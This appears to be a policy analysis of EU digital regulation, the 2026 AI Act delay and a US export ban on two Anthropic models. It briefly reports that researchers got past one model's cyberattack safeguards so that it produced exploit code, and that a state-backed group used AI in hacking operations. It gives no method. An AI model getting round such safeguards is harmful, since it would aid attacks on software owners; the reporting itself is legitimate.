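| Multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | September 2024 and April 2025 | GDPR | No licence for EU developers |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | October 2024 | DMA | 31 March 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring | September 2024 | DMA | Still missing in September 2025 |
| Live Translation with AirPods | September 2025 | DMA | December 2025 |
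| Siri AI on iPhone | September 2026 | DMA | Still missing in early November 2026 |

### Legal cost, bargaining or ordinary staging

A company that holds a product back may be avoiding a real legal cost, trying to make the rule unpopular, or blaming a regulator for a product it hasn't finished. The announcement will sound much the same in each case, so its wording is poor evidence of the reason. It's more useful to compare where, when and on which devices the company releases the product.

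Apple Intelligence and Siri AI both reached European Macs before iPhones and iPads. The Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad under the DMA, but not that of the Mac. Customers in the same countries could therefore use the same assistant first on the device outside the designation, which is strong evidence that the law affected Apple's decision. But this doesn't show whether compliance was too difficult or Apple just didn't want to share, because either reason would have led Apple to launch on the Mac, where the DMA didn't require it to share anything.

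Apple's gradual addition of languages could explain much of the Apple Intelligence delay in Europe, but only part of the Siri AI delay. In October 2026, Siri AI supported English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but not German, according to *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2*. German speakers would therefore have been waiting anyway, but French, Spanish and Portuguese speakers would not. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* suggests that Apple had not finished the assistant and found the EU convenient to blame, and predicts a European release in spring 2027. Apple has also withheld Siri AI in China while it deals with local requirements, according to Business Standard's *Regulators refusing to engage*, so the EU is not the only market where it cites regulation.

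Bargaining is the hardest explanation for a delay to confirm from outside the company. A company using a delay to bargain would publicise it, attach it to a demand, and later release the product largely unchanged. Apple did the first two in September 2025, but a company with a real compliance problem would also complain and ask for a different law. Internal launch plans from before the dispute would be better evidence. If they already set a later date for Europe, the law did not cause that part of the delay.

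The eventual launch of Siri AI in Europe may help explain the delay. If Apple opens equivalent functions to rival assistants on the same day, it probably spent the delay on engineering and legal work. If Siri AI launches alongside German-language support, with no change in the law or its enforcement and no new access for rivals, a staged rollout becomes the better explanation. If the Commission accepts a transition period that it refused in June, Apple will have gained from waiting.

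The text of the law was almost the same in Britain as in the EU, but Meta made a different decision there, so the reason must be how regulators behaved or how Meta hoped to influence them. Meta also said that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data. If that is true, the GDPR didn't prevent such training in general, although Meta may have faced closer scrutiny than they did.

### Who paid for the missing products

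Meta's decision mainly hurt European developers. Meta gave Llama away, so it lost little direct income in Europe, and consumers could still buy products that foreign companies had built on the models. European software companies had to choose another model, while their American competitors did not. Good substitutes limited the damage. Mistral had released Pixtral, an open model that could read images, two weeks before Llama 3.2, and Alibaba also offered open multimodal models. Meta's decision therefore gave Mistral an opportunity, though it had to compete with a Chinese company for the same customers. The availability of these alternatives does not show that customers switched to them.

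Apple's delays left European iPhone owners without some features, though Apple did not charge them less for their phones. Apple also said that developers located in the EU could not test or use the new Siri AI features in their iPhone apps. Apple would lose money only if Europeans bought fewer phones or kept their old ones longer.

Rival assistants gained little from Siri AI's absence. They faced a weaker competitor on European iPhones, but Apple only has to give them equivalent access once it launches the feature for its own users. Until then, Mistral and OpenAI don't get the deeper access to the iPhone that the Commission wants for them. Apple can open its phones to some extent when it chooses or has to. According to BGR, the update that brought Live Translation to Europe also let Japanese users assign the iPhone's side button to another company's voice assistant, though that is a much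 smaller concession than access to a user's messages.

### Measured effects on entry, investment and adoption

Individual launches cannot show the overall economic cost of European rules. The best measurements concern the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It finds that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. These counts alone are a poor measure of the harm, since many apps have hardly any users. But developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and some of the missing ones would have been popular. Taking this into account, the paper's economic model estimates that consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) falls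 by about a third in the long run.

The timing makes the GDPR a plausible cause, but the study does not fully isolate its effect. An app from any country can have European users, so there was no large group of similar apps unaffected by the law. Other changes in the Play Store around the same time could also have affected the numbers.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture funding in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to American ventures, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the money raised in an average deal by 39.6%. The American comparison helps isolate the law's effect, provided that European and American funding would otherwise have followed the same trend. The study covers only the first months, when investors may have postponed deals until they understood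 the law. American start-ups with European customers also had to comply, so the measured difference would understate the law's effect.

No comparable measurement exists for the AI Act's effect on multimodal models or assistants, and the best-known cost figures are forecasts from 2021. The Commission estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk AI system, costing about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply with the Act and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, together adding roughly 5 to 9% to the system's cost. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, put the cost at up to €400,000 for a small or medium-sized firm and €31 billion over five years for the European economy. Much of the difference between the estimates for a single firm comes from the quality management system, which Mueller assumed the firm would have to build from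 scratch. A medical device maker that already has one would pay far less than a recruitment start-up that doesn't.

Both forecasts concern high-risk uses of AI in the Commission's first draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models. They therefore do not estimate what the final Act costs Mistral or OpenAI as model providers. They are more relevant to European firms that sell AI tools for hiring, credit or medicine, which may pass the cost on to their customers.

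AI use by businesses has grown under European rules. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 20.0% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The survey doesn't isolate the effect of any law. Use might have grown faster with lighter rules, and most of the AI Act's duties were not yet in force. The differences between member states are more informative, because the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act apply in all of them. In Denmark 42% of enterprises used AI, compared with about 5% in Romania. Common European rules cannot account for most of that gap, which more likely reflects differences in skills, company size and how far firms had already digitised their work.

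## What the EU postponed and what it kept in 2026

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the duties of general-purpose model providers in place. One interpretation is that the EU gave relief to companies that build AI into products, many of them European, and kept the burden on the mostly American makers of the largest models. Another is that the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. Late standards explain most of the delay, but not the permanent changes the EU made for manufacturers.

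### High-risk systems and the new dates

The high-risk label depends on what an AI system does, regardless of the size of its model. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I lists EU product safety laws. AI in a product covered by those laws is high-risk if it works as a safety component and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Providers of both kinds of system must manage risks, check their training data, document the AI, run a quality management system and monitor the AI after sale.

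The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay is therefore 16 months for a hiring tool and 12 months for the AI in a medical device.

The delay also has a lasting effect because the rules exempt existing designs. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply to it can keep selling the same type and model, without extra certification, until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption is worth more to makers of physical products such as medical devices, which may keep the same design for years, than to companies that sell recruitment software, which will probably change their designs sooner.

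Companies with generative systems already on the market got only four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking AI-generated content. A new ban applies from the same day to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

### The case for delay and the objections

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The main practical argument for it concerned harmonised standards, which turn a general legal requirement into technical steps. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard complies with the law. Without a standard, companies have to work out for themselves what authorities would accept. According to the Council of the European Union, the standards, guidance and compliance tools for high-risk systems were missing, and there were delays in designating the national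 authorities and the bodies that assess products.

The Commission therefore wanted to tie the start of the rules to the standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that the necessary tools existed, or twelve months after for products. The latest possible dates were December 2027 and, for products, August 2028.

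CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for those two dates to be fixed instead, and the EU fixed them. The Council and the Parliament's committees also preferred fixed dates, so the association's lobbying may not have decided the outcome. With fixed dates, companies get the full delay even if the standards arrive early, but they lose the link's protection if the standards are late again. SME United, which represents small firms, had wanted to keep the link for that reason.

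In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the broader political argument that accumulated rules raise compliance costs and keep new firms out of markets. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), published with the proposal, cited the report for the more cautious claim that accumulated rules have "sometimes" hurt competitiveness. Draghi could not draw on experience with the high-risk rules, which had not yet taken effect. His example from the AI Act was the extra duties for models above a training-compute threshold, which the Omnibus did not change.

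The effect of American pressure is harder to assess. Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high-risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech pushback* (2025) reported that the EU had already weakened environmental laws after objections from business and the American government, and that its technology rules faced similar opposition. That shows there was pressure, but not which provisions it changed. The EU kept the model duties, which would have been an obvious thing to cut if Washington's objections had decided the content.

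Opponents focused on safeguards. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights", and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay itself. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring providers to register an AI system in an EU database if it serves a listed purpose but they decide it is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow task. The EU's data protection bodies opposed this because registration lets authorities see who has claimed the exception.

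Parliament's committees restored a simplified registration duty and adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The final law keeps that duty and a softer version of the requirement that companies train their staff to understand AI. The Commission had wanted to replace the training requirement with encouragement from governments. The critics therefore won concessions on particular safeguards, but not on the delay.

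Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May after nine hours of talks. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics saw the EU as caving in to Big Tech. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

### The estimated savings

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. In Niestadt's breakdown, €222.75 million comes from changes to the staff training ("AI literacy") requirement and €68 million to €204 million from the delay. Another €2.5 million comes from extending the simpler rules for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. Draghi had called for special consideration for companies of that size, but the change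 accounts for less than 1% of the estimate. Using the lowest figure for the delay, the total is about €293 million.

The Commission added up what companies would save from the changes it could quantify. For registration, it assumed a saving of €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies 1,485 companies. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

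The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that this method counts savings but no costs. Without registration, authorities might have spent more to find high-risk systems, and governments that took over promoting AI literacy would have had to pay for it. Companies that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 might have to spend more to adapt.

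The largest item in the Commission's savings estimate is the least certain, because the legislators did not adopt the change it depends on. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. This softer duty will presumably save them something, but the Commission's figure doesn't show how much. Without that item, the estimate falls to between about €71 million and €207 million a year. The savings from the later dates are partly temporary, since most of the costs return when the rules start to apply.

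Two other published savings figures are easy to misread. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler rules for small and mid-sized companies. That is almost exactly the savings from the literacy change plus the €2.5 million for mid-caps, so nearly all of it probably came from the literacy change. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) projected savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole digital package, which covered data, cookies and cybersecurity as well as AI. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* cited the same figure as a sign of how heavy the burden was. Even at the highest estimate, the AI proposal would save only about €1.3 billion over three years.

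### The attempt to exempt industrial AI

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sought an exemption for industrial AI, with support from France and Italy. It would have freed many applications from the rules but kept the duties on models, nearly the reverse of what the three countries had proposed in 2023.

Manufacturers complained mainly that the AI Act overlapped with existing product rules. A company that sells an industrial robot already has to meet EU machinery rules, and the AI Act would have added a second set for the same machine. In a joint statement on 12 March 2026, several business organisations asked the EU to put the AI requirements for such products into the laws that already governed them. The Council adopted its negotiating position the next day and asked only for guidance on how the two sets of rules fit together. Parliament's committees proposed a lighter burden for AI in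 products that already had their own safety laws.

The negotiators had planned to finish on 28 April, but disagreement over the product laws in Annex I delayed the deal, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They eventually moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but for Section B the EU must write the requirements into each product's own law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for the other products. Machine makers will mainly deal with one law instead of two, but will still have to manage risks, document their systems and report serious incidents.

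The other eleven product laws in Section A, including those on medical devices, stayed there. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where these laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that the duplicate duties can lapse. The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. These changes help manufacturers but fall well short of the exemption Merz wanted.

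### What stayed for model providers

The Omnibus did not amend the model duties in Article 53 or the additional duties in Article 55 for models with systemic risk. The Commission's power to enforce these duties began in August 2026 as planned. Model providers gained one small concession, which allows them to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

Some companies that make both models and products got a stronger supervisor. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees model providers, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or group, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. It also has sole responsibility for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office can inspect business premises in the EU, order a company to give it access to a system, and impose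 penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. For a company with annual revenue of 65 billion, that would be up to about 8.9 million a day. But a single supervisor may save a large company from answering to 27 national ones.

The law also strengthens the position of companies that turn someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, such as a firm that adapts a general assistant to screen job applicants. The original supplier must hand over technical documentation, disclose known faults and allow access for testing. The Act already required suppliers to cooperate, but the Omnibus specifies what cooperation includes and adds fines for refusing. A supplier can avoid the duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, in which case the firm has to find another supplier. These duties are among the postponed rules, so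 American suppliers benefit from the delay too.

### Which explanation fits which provision

| Provision | Who is mainly affected | Explanation it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates for high-risk systems | All providers, European and foreign | Late standards |
| Fixed dates with no link to standards | All providers | Neither |
| Machinery moved to its own law | Machine makers | Relief for product makers |
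| Narrower definition of a safety component | Product makers | Relief for product makers |
| Fines for suppliers that refuse to help | Suppliers of AI systems and models | Relief for product makers |
| Model duties unchanged | Model providers, mostly American | Both |
| Softer AI literacy duty | All companies that provide or use AI | Neither |

The length of the delay supports the view that late standards caused it. If the EU had mainly wanted to help manufacturers, it probably would not have given them a delay four months shorter than the one for providers of hiring and credit software, a market in which American companies also compete. But late standards cannot explain why machinery moved permanently to another law. The regulation's stated reasons for that change are the overlap between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector.

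The unchanged model duties are weak evidence that the EU deliberately kept the pressure on American developers. Those duties had applied since August 2025, and providers already had a code of practice they could follow, so there was no similar reason to postpone them. The AI Office's new powers are stronger evidence, because legislators chose to add them. But these powers apply based on a company's structure rather than its nationality, and they cover Mistral's assistant as well as OpenAI's.

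The relief for manufacturers also applies regardless of nationality, so a Japanese company that exports machine tools to Germany gets the same treatment as its German competitors. European industry gains most where it has a large share of the market, as it does in machinery. The Jacques Delors Centre warns that in markets that foreign technology companies dominate, looser rules may strengthen those companies instead.

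## The American cut-off of June 2026 and the allies' response

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans quickly enough to comply, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Meta and Apple had previously held products back from Europe and blamed European rules. This time the US government cut off models already on sale, and the ban covered every foreign country regardless of its AI laws.

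### From the executive order to the lifting of controls

Ten days before the ban, President Donald Trump had promised a voluntary system. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Officials and developers would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it authorises no compulsory licensing.

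Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find flaws in their own systems.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company disabled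 both models but kept its others, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let part of the service return. His letter dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it at any time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

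| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

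Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing capacity for government tests. Foreign users therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product on terms their own governments had not negotiated.

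### The legal instrument and the problem of nationality

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that such letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could therefore act within three days of the models' release.

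The letter rested on two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence where goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

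The department took three new steps to apply these powers to a model on Anthropic's servers. First, it treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier American rule had covered only weights. Second, it treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give it authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that authority. Third, it used a regulation tied to particular countries to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

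American export law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, because the ban also applied to, for example, a German engineer working in Chicago. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

Checking passports at login would have left a further gap, because many people use a model without logging in to it. Their employer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, points to models embedded in internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents. The developer may know which company is paying but not which employee's work triggered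 a request. A New York bank with one Canadian analyst would have had to find every way that analyst's work could reach Fable 5.

### The American security case

Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could exploit the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable for Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. State-backed hackers already use commercial AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. A ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade, since such users can operate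 from any country.

The case against Fable 5 was weaker. Anthropic tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting its position. Kessler said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers at the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

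Relations between Anthropic and the government had been poor for months. The administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That gives grounds for suspecting retaliation, but officials were evidently worried about OpenAI too. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch only in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

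### Allied reactions and the talks at Évian

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said measures against them "should not be discriminatory against partners", Foo and Bayer of Reuters reported. He called the episode a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty. Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament, condemned Trump's decision in *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026) and called for faster investment in research and computing capacity. Aura Salla, a member of the Parliament and former Meta executive, wanted Europe to reserve its data and market for European technology first, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

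Politicians with little else in common amplified calls for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) names Gabriel Attal of Macron's party and the nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders among them. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), France's AI and Digital Council called the American decision a step towards making it normal for foreign services to cut off access.

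Downing Street asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web (2026). The same article lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among the organisations that lost access, though it also says the agency was still in talks with Anthropic a few days before the ban.

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France that week. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several countries' representatives discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, the proposal would let "trusted partners" use restricted American models, and one diplomat said these could be countries or companies. CEPA describes it as Lutnick's own proposal. RUSI found that the leaders' meeting with AI executives produced nothing conclusive and did not cover the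 directive.

Eleven days after the dinner, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his letter restoring Mythos 5, and the partners he had approved were American organisations. A German power company could not use the model, though a German employee of an approved American one could. Whether Washington approves countries or companies therefore matters a great deal to allies. An approved government could direct the model to its own hospitals and grid operators, but if Washington approves companies one at a time, that government has no say in which of them can use it to defend themselves.

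In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates whose brief is science and technology, said that trusted partners should take part in designing the controls rather than have something "imposed". A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, said he thought governments had decided to join American supply chain agreements, work with American technology where they could and "build around" what they couldn't. Regnier said after the controls ended that Brussels still wanted access to Mythos, but that EU legislation was not up for negotiation.

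### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Many allies moved closer to Washington even during the ban. On 25 June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips and infrastructure that AI needs. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU among Pax Silica's members, and reported that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity. The EU joined in a month when its citizens could not use Fable 5.

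The founding text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens with a commitment to mutual prosperity and recalls Trump's call for alliances that promote "trusted technology". It encourages allies to adopt American products but does not commit the United States to keeping them available. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes critics' objections that the initiative is non-binding and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Because the agreement is non-binding, no wording in it could have stopped the June directive.

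On 15 November ten participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement, which proposes five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
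- the adoption of "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI, in key sectors
- cooperation across the supply chain
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
- security and resilience

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were not among the signatories. Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected them to sign the following week. As of 16 November, the Commission had not signed. Key4biz reported in *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* that Brussels had reservations about the vague definitions, the reference to superintelligence and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate.

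The declaration comes closest to promising access in its preamble, where the participants recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". This states a shared interest but gives no country a right to a particular model. Key4biz describes the whole text as a non-binding political agreement that guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centres or AI models. The preamble also reaffirms cooperation in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access". Washington could cite that passage when asking allies to tighten their export controls, but an ally that loses access to a model has no equally specific passage to cite.

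### Bargaining for access

Of the three responses allies have considered, bargaining has the broadest support among people who doubt that Europe can catch up soon. Dada proposes a coalition of middle powers that would pool chip technology with Canadian, French and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise in AI security. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European frontier project would be so expensive.

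The June episode is discouraging evidence about allies' bargaining power. Britain has close security ties with the United States, and its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet it could not get an exemption. The controls ended after Anthropic changed its filter and made commitments to Washington, and there is no sign that allied pressure decided the matter. But the coalition Dada describes did not exist, so its bargaining power remains untested. Each ally was largely asking for itself, and none had a credible threat ready.

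Such a coalition's measures would take effect more slowly than Washington's. Washington can stop access to a hosted model in an evening. If the Netherlands refused to sell new lithography machines, American chip makers could keep using the ones they had, and the damage would build up over months or years. It would also hurt the allies' own companies, which need the chips. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure Washington is under to reproduce its product at home. American lawmakers are already pressing the allies with a bill to extend US export restrictions on Dutch and Japanese lithography machines.

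The size of their markets gives allies leverage more quickly, because American developers need foreign revenue to pay for their next models. This gives the companies a reason to lobby for their foreign customers, as Anthropic did. But a government that fears Chinese military intelligence may accept a loss of sales that no company would.

Allies would also have to decide what to ask for. The Chicago Policy Review article proposes an allied-access framework that would state what determines the level of capability an ally receives, when Washington may restrict it and what protects the ally from sudden withdrawal. In exchange, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer. This is more realistic than asking for an unconditional guarantee, since it addresses the American fear of diversion. However, it would hurt allied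 firms' competitiveness, because they would have to comply with American security conditions as well as their own governments' rules.

### Building models at home

The ban strengthened the case for domestic models, and some projects were already under way. The Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, which includes an open-source strategy and a proposed law to expand cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". French politicians called for faster support for Mistral.

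A domestic model would protect a country from another letter like Lutnick's only if it were good enough to replace the American one. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025, according to the Chicago Policy Review. That is more than five times the total Haag gives for the EU from 2013 to 2024. A developer that catches up with one generation of models also has to pay for the next. The Decoder lists Europe's shortage of large data centres and power generation among the barriers.

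Money would not remove every dependence on the United States either. A European developer would still need advanced chips, and Washington can restrict their export. Such a restriction would take longer to have an effect than a cut-off of model access, because chips already installed in Europe would keep working. A European developer would therefore add to a country's sovereignty by giving it more warning, which is valuable in a crisis.

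Salla's proposal to reserve the market would help domestic developers find customers. But if the domestic model were weaker, manufacturers and banks that had to buy it would accept a daily disadvantage to avoid a larger loss on the rare occasions when Washington intervened. Subsidising a model without obliging anyone to use it would spread the cost among taxpayers. A narrower policy would build domestic capacity only where losing access would be intolerable, such as in defence or power-grid protection.

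### Open-weight models as insurance

An organisation that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the US government does. This protection is cheap because someone else has already paid to train the model. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to make other countries rely more on open ones, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

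Anthropic's own tests offer some support for the idea. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the weights of its Kimi models. A foreign security team could therefore have continued that work without an American company. But the tests covered only the tasks in a single report, and RUSI finds that closed models are still better at the most demanding work on exploiting software flaws. A hospital or water company that lost access to Mythos 5 could not have fully replaced it.

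Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Chicago Policy Review article warns that turning to the Chinese AI ecosystem would create a deeper dependence that is harder to contest. This warning applies more to Chinese cloud services and future versions than to a downloaded copy, which Beijing can't switch off. Users still have to check the copy for hidden flaws and can't be sure that the developer will publish its next model.

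An open model also works as insurance only if the user has prepared. The user needs machines that can run the model, staff who can maintain it and software that does not depend on one supplier's API. If a hypothetical firm earns 10,000 a day more with the best American model than with its fallback, an 18-day cut-off would cost it 180,000. If the firm expects one such cut-off every five years, the average loss is 36,000 a year. Having an open model as a fallback may be worth far more than that, because a firm with no fallback loses everything the AI contributes, not just the difference between two models.

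### Losing access as a competitiveness risk

Critics of the directive argue that unpredictable limits will drive allies towards the alternatives that the US government wants to prevent. Allies have little basis for predicting the next limit because the test that identifies a restricted model is classified, the letters go privately to individual companies, and the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. Cooperating with the government may not prevent a ban either. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before banning it. Mayer Brown points to a more predictable method, in which the department would publish a control, based on technical parameters, that applied to every developer.

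There is less evidence that allies have turned away. The EU's sovereignty package predates the ban, and in the following weeks European officials asked for more access to American models and joined Pax Silica. Governments seem to be hedging, which does little harm to the United States as long as its models remain clearly better. The objection will be stronger if allied companies start choosing a weaker supplier because it is more dependable.

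The cut-off probably did little economic damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms can have come to depend on it, and those that did could use Opus 4.8 instead. Allied firms also lost little ground to American ones at first, because Anthropic's American customers had no access to either model from 12 to 26 June. Allied firms were at a disadvantage from 26 June, when approved American organisations regained Mythos 5 and foreign ones did not.

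Another ban might be more selective. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider controls that check AI users' nationality. Once developers and their customers have such controls, they could obey a similar directive without cutting off Americans, and allied firms would then lose a tool that their American competitors kept.

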